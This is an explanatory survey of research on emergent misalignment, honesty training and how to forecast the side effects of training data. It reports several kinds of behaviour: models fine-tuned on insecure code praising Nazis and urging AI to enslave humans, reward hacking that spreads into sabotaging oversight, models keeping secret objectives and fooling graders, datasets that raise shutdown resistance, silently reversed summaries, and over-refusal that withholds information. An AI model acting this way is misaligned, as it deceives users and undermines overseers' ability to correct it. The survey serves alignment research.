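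Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored.

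The fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans (2025) describes how he and his co-authors narrowed down the cause of the misalignment. When they replaced the insecure code with secure code, the model showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. When they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it and give a reason, such as teaching, they found "basically" none. Unlike a jailbroken model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, the model trained on insecure code mostly still refused them,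 so its problem differed from the loss of refusals that harmless fine-tuning can cause.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples as the teaching control and found significant misalignment when a test question said that the task was for educational purposes. Giving a reason in the training data had only confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled that data.

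The size of the effect depends heavily on the data and the questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created new narrow datasets to make the effect easier to study. They fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In the paper's online version, these models give misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and are almost always coherent. An open Qwen model trained on insecure code was misaligned 6% of the time and incoherent 33%.

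A reader's comment on that version disputes how broad the effect is. The commenter points out that on the questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code was hardly above the jailbroken model's 5.2%. The commenter also argues that bad medical advice is much closer to other bad advice than insecure code is, so the higher rates come from easier generalisation. That is a fair point about the comparison, but the generalisation is still considerable, since 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on sports advice had nothing to do with sport.

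### Whether anyone had expected it

Betley told Quanta Magazine that the result was "a totally accidental finding". His group had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked the model trained on insecure code to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100. They started asking it about other subjects only after that.

The discovery was accidental, but a survey of experts is better evidence that the result was hard to predict. Betley and colleagues ran the survey before publishing, so hindsight could not affect the answers. According to Turner and colleagues, the answers showed that the result was highly unexpected. Their post gives no figures, so it is unclear how many of the experts, if any, guessed even the direction of the change.

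### Outdated bird names

In a second paper from 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training data can have broad effects without containing anything harmful. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the data. Each example asks for a species of bird, and the reply is one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. After training on these names, GPT-4.1 answered all kinds of questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For instance, it said that the United States has 38 states. The effect was much weaker in open models.

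Clarke and colleagues then found that adding ordinary data can strengthen the effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples with outdated bird names, in which every request began with the name Michael. When they mentioned Michael in unrelated questions, 8.1% of the answers had a nineteenth-century character. They then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with current bird names, to the training data. The rate rose to 71.9% for questions that mentioned Michael but stayed low for other names.

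A simple regression offers a possible explanation. Let a be how strongly the model links the old-fashioned manner to naming birds, and b how strongly it links that manner to Michael. The outdated names always come with both, so they only establish that

a + b = 1

Clarke and colleagues argue that training then puts most of the weight on a, which has no effect on questions about other subjects. The ordinary examples name birds without the old-fashioned manner, so they push a towards 0. This leaves b close to 1, so any question that mentions Michael now brings out the old-fashioned manner. A developer who tests or filters each dataset separately can therefore miss an effect that appears only when the datasets are combined.

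### Cheating on coding tasks

The experiments described so far trained models to imitate example replies. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found similarly broad effects from reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where a model learned reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task). According to third-party notes by persona-garden-patch, *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it prone to sabotage and led it to express a desire for world domination.

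MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread by changing how the training prompts described reward hacking. If the prompt says that reward hacking is allowed on the task, a model that does it is following instructions. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it to train its production models.

OpenAI's results were less uniform. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. But when they trained a model on real coding tasks where it learned reward hacking, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned. Either company's results on reward hacking would have been a poor basis for predicting how far the effects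 would spread in the other's experiments.

Inoculation prompting has side effects of its own. Dubiński and colleagues tested it in fine-tuning on three datasets, including insecure code. Inoculation removed misalignment on ordinary questions, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. This happened less when the model had written the training replies itself or when the replies included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses, so the problem may be smaller in that setting.

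### The persona explanation

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers the most developed explanation of these results. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including the many kinds of people who wrote its training text and the fictional characters in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, even in ways the example doesn't show.

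An example with invented numbers shows how this explains the teaching control. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 1,000. A malicious assistant puts a hidden flaw in half of its code, while a helpful one does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.05 = 10, so they are even after three. But if the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, a helpful assistant is about as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

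Training doesn't literally perform this calculation. If it did, 6,000 flawed replies would make the model almost certainly malicious, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time, even on the selected questions. The explanation therefore gives the direction of the side effect but not its size. Even the direction may be unclear, because a careless programmer would also write insecure code, and Marks and colleagues note that a sarcastic character could also give wrong medical answers.

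Some evidence from inside the models supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o's activations, and artificially strengthening it made the original model misaligned. In their written reasoning, some of the team's reasoning models also described themselves as a "bad boy" or another character.

The persona explanation would be less plausible if models became broadly misaligned after training on replies that a decent assistant could also have given. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports something close to this. After fine-tuning on harmless preferences about aesthetics, 5.88% of a model's coherent answers were misaligned, and after fine-tuning on scatological preferences, 4.52% were. Earlier researchers had found a rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

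These rates are low enough to need cautious interpretation. On OpenAI's test, a version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% before any narrow fine-tuning, because of its behaviour on a few specific subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. The persona explanation is testable only if someone specifies before training which character they expect the model to adopt. Otherwise, a supporter could fit the explanation to almost any result, for example by saying that unusual tastes suggest an unusual character.

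Turner and colleagues found much more misalignment when they made the medical advice in their training data worse, for example by telling the user to eat a rusty nail instead of wrongly recommending iron supplements. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, however, found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice. Worse advice may suggest a crueller character, and subtle errors may suggest a more deceitful one, but neither explanation would have helped a developer decide beforehand which dataset was more dangerous.

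### Ordinary learning and internal geometry

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, name two main rivals to the persona explanation. One is that the side effects come from ordinary learning, in which a model applies what it learns to new prompts, most strongly to those that resemble its training data, unless other examples teach it to behave differently there. Evans gave a partly similar account in his talk. He said that insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious assistant, so training on it makes the model slightly more malicious at each step, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

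If this is right, harmless traits should spread as well as harmful ones, the spread should weaken as prompts become less similar to the training data, and counterexamples in that data should limit the spread. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments fit the last two predictions. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string.

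The same pattern appeared with recipes. After training on data in which fish recipes contained poison and other recipes were normal, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

If a trait spread to distant subjects but left similar ones unchanged, that would be evidence against ordinary learning as the explanation. But it is hard to decide which subjects count as similar. Insecure code and a question about what to do when bored, for example, have almost nothing in common on the surface. If subjects are similar whenever the model treats them as similar, researchers can identify them only by training the model or examining its internals.

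*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) makes the related proposal that narrow fine-tuning wears away the alignment a model learned earlier. If so, models with little safety training should be largely immune to emergent misalignment. The evidence is mostly against this. Evans reports emergent misalignment in models that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the normal one.

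The other rival explanation that Ye and colleagues name is geometric. If a model represents insecure code and other harmful conduct in similar ways, a parameter change that encourages one will tend to encourage the other, much as a step on one loss changes another when their gradients overlap. A developer could in principle measure this overlap before training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, finding that the activations produced by test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the model's answers to them would be afterwards.

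This explanation would be doubtful if broad misalignment appeared where the measured overlap was small, or if equally misaligned models had changed internally in unrelated ways. The evidence on the second point is mixed. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. All three also shifted by similar amounts towards the same set of misaligned answers. But the medical model had written those answers, and models can behave similarly without having changed internally in similar ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that evidence for a stable internal signature is limited.

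*An Emergent Mirage* also shows how an incidental feature of the data can mislead researchers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that 200 harmless examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. In the later experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to work almost at once, mostly because the aligned and misaligned replies differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

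The explanations may also be partly compatible, because a persona could be a direction in the model's activations that ordinary training strengthens. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers have developed these explanations on different models and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test them against each other. Ye and colleagues add that each explanation implies a way to forecast side effects. They say too few examples existed to test such forecasts, so they built a collection of several thousand examples.

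### What became predictable after the first finding

Once emergent misalignment was known, researchers could guess that other kinds of harmful advice would have a similar effect. Turner and colleagues built their three datasets on that assumption, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Researchers could also guess from the teaching control that permission in the prompt would limit the spread. These guesses were reasonable and mostly right about the direction of the effects, but they did not cover their size.

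Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, went further and predicted size. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic replies in one domain, such as medical advice, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in that domain and in others. The two rates approximately follow a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

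Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, the forecast for a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions is −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3, or unsafe answers to about 62% of questions in the other domain. For a model at 50% on medical questions, the forecast is about 31%.

To test the method, they fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so using these settings to reduce the spread would also weaken what the model learned in the training domain.

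A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the choice of which layers to train did change the slope (β) for unsafe answers. Training only the first three layers gave a β of 0.63 for the spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, while training only the last three gave 0.37. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which spread almost completely to the other domains.

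There were exceptions, such as the spread from sports to medical advice, where one model had a slope of 0.16 and the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. To use the method, a developer also needs earlier models trained on the same kind of data, and has to fine-tune the new model and measure its behaviour in the training domain first. The developer can therefore use it to estimate how far a known problem has spread, but not to discover an unknown one before training.

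Several later results still contradicted researchers' expectations. Betley and colleagues' original paper had treated the teaching control as free of misalignment, but a later experiment with different prompts showed that it was not. Clarke and colleagues note that clean data would be expected to dilute an effect or leave it unchanged, but they found the opposite. The persona explanation fits the bird-name result well, but Marks and colleagues applied it only after the result was known, and it doesn't explain why the effect was so much weaker in open models. Anthropic had studied how misconduct spreads from reward hacking in its own models, but its business training still made Opus 4.7 less honest.

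## Training for honesty and its side effects

Narrow training can improve a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks as well as worsen it. In 2025, three researchers fine-tuned a model to admit mistakes in its answers to school questions, and it also admitted to secret objectives in long, unrelated tasks. But the same training made it give false answers far more often, and an attempt to remove that side effect also removed much of the honesty.

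### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) call their method self-report fine-tuning. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 high-school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and turned each question into two short conversations. In one, the model answers correctly and, when the user asks whether that was true, says yes. In the other, it gives the incorrect answer and, when asked the same thing, admits it was false. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the incorrect answers.

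The researchers then tested the model on four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In the system prompt, they gave the model a second objective alongside its ordinary job and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, for example, the model had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers questioned it about its aims.

Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted to one when it had one and almost never when it didn't. Li and colleagues summarise this with an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the questioning uncovers (recall, R) with the share of admissions that are true (precision, P):

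F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score rose from 0 to 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The trained model still pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as the original.

Some of the confessions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. The instruction to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, so a model that follows system prompts less often will confess more. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. They think this drop contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

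The larger side effect was a loss of accuracy. The trained model gave false answers to 39% of new questions like those in its training data, though 96% of the time it correctly reported whether its answer was true. Li and colleagues expected such a loss because half of their example answers were false. On three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, the model did about as well as GPT-4.1 when prompted to reason step by step.

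Li and colleagues had to train the model on the false answers as well as the admissions. When they trained it only on the admissions and just showed it the false answers, it revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly 99% of the time, so it had little to learn from the admissions. Training on the false answers alone cut that figure to 72%. This left errors for the admissions to correct, which Li and colleagues suggest produced larger updates and made honesty spread more widely.

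### Mistakes from outside and the model's own

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to prevent the loss of accuracy. They reasoned that GPT-4.1 could learn to admit errors without learning to make new ones if the false answers in the training data were mistakes it already makes.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. They used these to make two datasets with the same questions and conversation wording. The false answers in one dataset came from the model's own wrong replies, while those in the other were wrong options the model never chose.

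| Measure | GPT-4.1 before training | Trained on outside mistakes | Trained on its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| Admission score under orders to hide mistakes | about 5 | 48 | 5 |

The admission score is the percentage of wrong answers that the model admits are wrong, minus the percentage of correct answers that it wrongly disowns. (The two rows may describe different models, because the researchers prepared the data in two formats and measured factual errors in only one.)

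As the researchers had forecast, the change removed nearly all of the extra errors. But their forecast about honesty was wrong. When told to hide its mistakes, the model trained on its own errors was no more honest than GPT-4.1 without the added training. It also scored much lower than the other model at admitting hidden objectives, with the widest gap on open-ended questions.

The first row also shows that the original side effect was broader than it had seemed. The model from the 2025 experiment got 43% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, although neither team had used SimpleQA for training. The false answers seem to have spread to other short factual questions but not to problems the model reasons through.

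Li and colleagues found a possible explanation in 2025. If a model believes its wrong answers, training it to call them false teaches it to contradict itself rather than to be candid. The researchers used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, and trained one model to say that answers it believed were false and another to stand by them. Honesty hardly generalised in the first model but generalised much further in the second, even though the second model's reports were factually wrong.

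Chaurasia and colleagues tested the prediction that training on rarer mistakes would make a model more honest about hidden objectives. They trained one model on mistakes that GPT-4.1 made 13% of the time on average and another on mistakes it made 65% of the time, but the two scored almost the same. Both models also rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives, so training on their own mistakes hadn't merely taught them to reject their own answers.

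These tests are small, and nearly all the results come from one training run per dataset on a single model. The researchers also could not tell whether it mattered that an answer came from outside or that the model never believed it, because the model never believed any of the outside answers. They call the evidence about the cause inconclusive and the project a negative result.

A developer can still use the original method without releasing the less accurate model. Li and colleagues had the unmodified GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then had the trained copy answer questions about the transcripts. The copy detected hidden objectives slightly less well and revealed fewer details. It was also easier to mislead when the system prompt supplied an innocent cover story.

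### Confessions with a separate reward

Li and colleagues trained the answer and the admission together, so the model learned to give false answers along with honest reports. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that rewards the two separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is prompted by a system message to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

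Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a task earns a reward of 0.6 and a faked result that fools the grader earns 1.0. If a single reward covers both the result and the model's report on it, and admitting the fake reduces that reward to 0, the model earns most by faking the result and denying it. If the report is rewarded separately for accuracy, the fake still earns 1.0 when the model admits it, so the model earns most by faking the result and admitting it.

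OpenAI observed this pattern when it deliberately trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader, so its answers scored higher with that grader but lower with a stronger one. The confessions were scored by an equally weak grader but became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one.

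Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 22% if it broke them in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions.

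Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removed the conflict between scoring well and reporting honestly, at least in these tests. It did not remove the incentive to misbehave, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The conflict would return if a developer lowered the answer's reward whenever the model confessed. OpenAI used relatively little computation and data, and calls the work a proof of concept.

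The model in OpenAI's experiment confessed to its own failures, which seems at odds with Chaurasia and colleagues' finding that a model's own mistakes make poor training material. This may be because a model can often detect that it has taken a shortcut, while a wrong answer to a factual question may give no such clue. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model's reasoning includes a caveat that its counts may not be exact, but the model still labels each sentence with the required number. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups also used different models and training methods.

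### Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared a wider range of methods. It used five settings in which Claude models make false statements despite evidence that they know better. In two, an ordinary Claude model lies under pressure from the prompt. In the other three, the researchers had trained the model to conceal something, such as its ability to solve maths problems or a goal it was pursuing.

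The best training method used examples unrelated to the five settings. In one example, a system prompt tells the model to act as a car adviser and play down dangerous faults, and the model admits this when the user asks about deceptive instructions. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code or ordinary web text helped much less, so the gain was not simply a result of further training weakening the models' ability to lie.

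Wang and colleagues at Anthropic also tried to keep honesty separate from the model's normal behaviour. They trained an "honest-only" mode that a special marker in the prompt switches on. The separation was incomplete, since the model still sometimes lied in that mode and became more honest outside it. Training one output can therefore change another even when the two have separate objectives. One would expect this when both depend on the same parameters, and it could apply to confessions too.

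Wang and colleagues mention lost ability and refusal to take part in harmless fiction as possible side effects, but their main results measure only honesty and lie detection, so it is unclear what side effects the gain in honesty had. For some purposes, a developer may be able to avoid further training. In the setting with a hidden goal, sampling four replies with a good honesty prompt and looking for at least one honest reply worked about as well as their best method with a single reply.

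### Honesty against harmlessness

In one of the five settings, honesty may not be what a developer wants. The user announces a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's wifi password, and then asks a multiple-choice question about how to do it. Claude usually refuses, so the researchers forced it to pick an option, and it picked a wrong one. With their best method, it was honest on roughly 80% of such questions, meaning it gave the user the correct answer. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether the correct or the wrong answer is better. A model that is free to refuse can avoid both lying and helping by openly declining.

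But models don't always decline openly. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 22 versions of language models to summarise documents in one sentence. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which fitted what models treat as true in one and contradicted it in the other. If a document reports that a study confirmed 2 + 2 = 5, a faithful summary repeats that claim, with or without a separate note that it is false. A summary that gives 2 + 2 = 4 as the study's finding reverses the document's claim with no sign of the change.

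Every model with alignment training was less faithful to the documents that contradicted it, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. This measures faithfulness rather than honesty, because the researchers did not establish what each model took the document to mean. But the models summarised the versions that agreed with them almost perfectly, so poor reading probably doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the gap consists of refusals, which are not silent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed only 1.3%. Tülu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed 6.2% of these documents after fine-tuning on example replies, and 46.9% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. Such reversals may be rarer in practice. On 328 real posts containing health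 misinformation, seven models produced only two reversals in 4,592 replies, although they often softened the posts' claims.

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether safety training causes the gap by repeating Tülu's training on a smaller model, with and without the safety data. The table shows the results after preference training.

| Measure | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
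| Safety score | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| Capability score | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Faithfulness gap, all documents | 21.8 points | 20.2 points |

Removing the safety data improved faithfulness by 7.5 points on unsafe or sensitive documents, so safety training does make reporting less faithful there. But the overall gap narrowed by only 1.6 points, partly because faithfulness got slightly worse on documents with false facts or wrong mathematics. Most of the gap must have another cause. Capability also fell without the safety data, so this experiment showed no alignment tax.

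The conflict comes partly from a flaw in the training method. When the researchers rebuilt the preference data to favour faithful summaries, the overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Instructing models to report only what the document states was less reliable and made five of 15 models less faithful. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, had often repeated the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which was both faithful and candid, but the instruction ruled out disclaimers.

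### "Cannot be determined"

A possible conflict of this kind appeared in Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. Anthropic tested it on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. For example, a text might describe a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old setting up a printer, followed by the question of who struggled with it. The correct answer is "unknown" if the text doesn't say, and the younger person if the text adds that the younger person gave up.

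Opus 4.8 answered 99.9% of the first kind of question correctly, the same as Opus 4.7. On the second kind, where the text contains the answer, its accuracy was 72.1%, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. About 97% of its errors on these questions were the reply "cannot be determined", so it wrongly gave that reply to about 27% of them. Its few other errors showed little bias towards or against stereotypes. Anthropic ran the test without extended reasoning or a system prompt, so the rate may differ in its products.

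Anthropic describes this as over-refusal rather than bias. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that reading but warns that the behaviour could turn out to be a "soft withholding of information". The reply "cannot be determined" is a claim about the text, and here it is false. The benchmark can't show whether the model has found the answer, but if it has, the reply is dishonest in a way that "I would rather not say" would not be.

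Anthropic does not name a cause in training for the drop. It could be a side effect of training Opus 4.8 to abstain when unsure, since the model also declined more factual questions than Opus 4.7. But a general habit of abstaining should affect all subjects about equally, and the gap between the two models was largest for questions about disability and nationality. That suggests caution about sensitive topics. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the business training that Anthropic removed.

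Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity tests overall, so the problem may have persisted. Researchers could test the cause directly by replacing the sensitive groups in each text with neutral ones, such as left-handed and right-handed people, and changing nothing else. If the model then answered correctly, its errors would be due to the sensitive subject rather than difficulty reading the text.

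## Forecasts made by reading the training data

Researchers discovered the side effects of Anthropic's business training and of Betley and colleagues' insecure code only after training, although someone could have examined the data first. In 2026, two groups tested how much a reader can predict from training data alone. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) had claimed that neither people nor leading language models can do this effectively, but the two groups' results were somewhat better, at least for models.

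### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

Ye and colleagues, of Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built a collection of 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 requests and replies. Each makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours: encouraging self-harm, suggesting drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, writing as if in the nineteenth century, losing composure when criticised, recommending academic careers, or siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. They used automated methods to write, rewrite or select data that produces a chosen behaviour without openly showing it, and kept the datasets that worked.

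They measured three properties of each dataset. One was its effect, which they measured by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on the dataset and giving it between 75 and 96 test prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. A dataset qualified if the average score was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model and at least three answers scored above 0.

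A language model judged the datasets' naturalness by comparing two at a time and choosing the one that looked more like real training data. The researchers combined 16 comparisons per dataset into a rating like those used in chess. Many of the datasets rated as high as a sample of Tülu 3's public training data, while the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment usually rated far lower.

Surprise here means how badly language models predicted the effect from the data. In the multiple-choice version, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each picked one of the eight behaviours. In the open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four likely side effects without seeing the eight options, and a judge model compared its guesses with the intended behaviour.

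In one dataset, users ask how to thicken a beef stew, fix a printer and start a portfolio for a new career, and the replies are ordinary advice. After training on this dataset, the small model encouraged self-harm to some degree in 5 of 80 answers. None of the three GPT-5.6 models had picked that behaviour in its forecast.

An effect of five answers out of 80 is small and may not recur when the training is repeated. Ye and colleagues repeated the training on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, and only 66% again met that version's stricter standard for the intended behaviour. Nobody could reliably predict an effect that appears in some runs of the same training but not in others.

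The effects seem to depend largely on the data rather than on the particular model, which is necessary for predicting them from the data alone. In 72% of cases, the dataset also raised the behaviour in all five other models the researchers tried, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effect all three GPT-5.6 models had identified and 53% for those all three had missed. Some of this agreement may reflect the effect of fine-tuning on any data, because the researchers later found that ordinary training data was enough to pass their original threshold for some behaviours.

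### Researchers and a language model on the same test

Ye and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most at PhD level, to predict the effects of 64 datasets. Each participant read nine datasets. One was an attention check that openly showed the behaviour, and four people failed it. The other 21 made 168 predictions in total.

Participants first saw ten examples from a dataset and could open the rest. After at least 45 seconds, the eight behaviours appeared in random order and the participant chose one. The median time per dataset was 2.6 minutes.

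The researchers had planned to count only the intended behaviour as correct, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. After the study, they found that every dataset also raised at least one of the other seven behaviours. They therefore retrained a model on each dataset twice and also accepted any behaviour that appeared both times. Under this rule, a random guess is right about half the time.

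| What counts as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behaviour that the dataset raises | 50% | 63% | 86% |

Under the more generous rule, the participants scored 13 points above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 20 points. Under the original rule, they scored 8 points above chance, with an interval of similar width. They were therefore probably better than chance, but not by much.

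The forecasts were no more accurate than ignoring the data and always giving the same answer. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always predicting an increase would have been right at least 67% of the time. The original small model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Ye and colleagues suspect that resistance rose so often because fine-tuning on almost any data makes the model engage with these questions instead.

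GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, benefited from this. It made 192 predictions, three per dataset, and 82 of them missed the intended behaviour. In 64 of those 82 it chose resisting shutdown, and 44 of those 64 counted as correct. The 86% therefore overstates how well it reads a dataset. The comparison between 57% and 21% is fairer, and it still clearly favours the model.

However, the 57% depends on how the researchers chose the sample. For each behaviour, they picked eight datasets: two that all three GPT-5.6 models had identified, two that only two models had, two that only one had, and two that none had. This fixed the three models' average accuracy on the sample at 50%, whatever it was on the whole collection.

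People and models tended to find the same datasets difficult. Participants scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three models had identified and 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its statement that accuracy falls as surprise rises.) Participants also found natural-looking data harder, scoring 22 points above chance on the least natural third of the datasets and 7 points above chance on the most natural third.

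Larger models were not reliably better at predicting side effects. The three sizes of GPT-5.6, from cheapest to most expensive, scored 81%, 88% and 86% on the 64 datasets under the generous rule. The most expensive model named the intended behaviour more often, at 61% compared with 44% and 45%. But across the full collection, it was the most accurate only on datasets made by certain methods, and a cheaper model did best on the others. This is weak evidence about scale in general, because it comes from three models in one family and uses price as a proxy for size.

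### Choosing from a list and guessing unprompted

These scores do not measure how often forecasts succeed on ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose effects would surprise a reader. Many ordinary side effects, such as increased flattery after training on flattering replies, may be easier to predict.

The test also couldn't measure false alarms, because every dataset in it had an effect and readers had to choose one. The researchers tried offering the models a "none of the above" option but removed it because the models chose it too often. A developer screening real data would need that option, since most of the behaviours they worry about will not change in any given run.

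A developer also doesn't have a list of eight behaviours that is certain to contain the right one, so the open-ended results are closer to their situation. Across the whole collection, the best of Claude Opus 4.8's guesses compared with the intended behaviour as follows.

| Best of up to four guesses | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Full match | 19% |
| Partial match | 37% |
| Weak or ambiguous match | 25% |
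| No match | 19% |

Even with four attempts, the model fully described the intended behaviour for only about one dataset in five. The scoring was fairly lenient, because the judge saw the fine-tuned model's answers and could credit a guess that described the behaviour in other words. On the multiple-choice version, at least one of the three GPT-5.6 models picked the right behaviour for 80% of the collection. The two figures come from different models and scoring rules, but having a list of options clearly helps. The researchers did not give human participants an open-ended version.

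Some of the unmatched guesses correctly predicted a behaviour other than the intended one. In the later version of the collection, 96% of the datasets that reproduced their intended behaviour also raised at least one of the 17 others, and the average was four. When Ye and colleagues also counted guesses that matched these other behaviours, the share of datasets with no match fell from 9% to 2% in the sample they checked.

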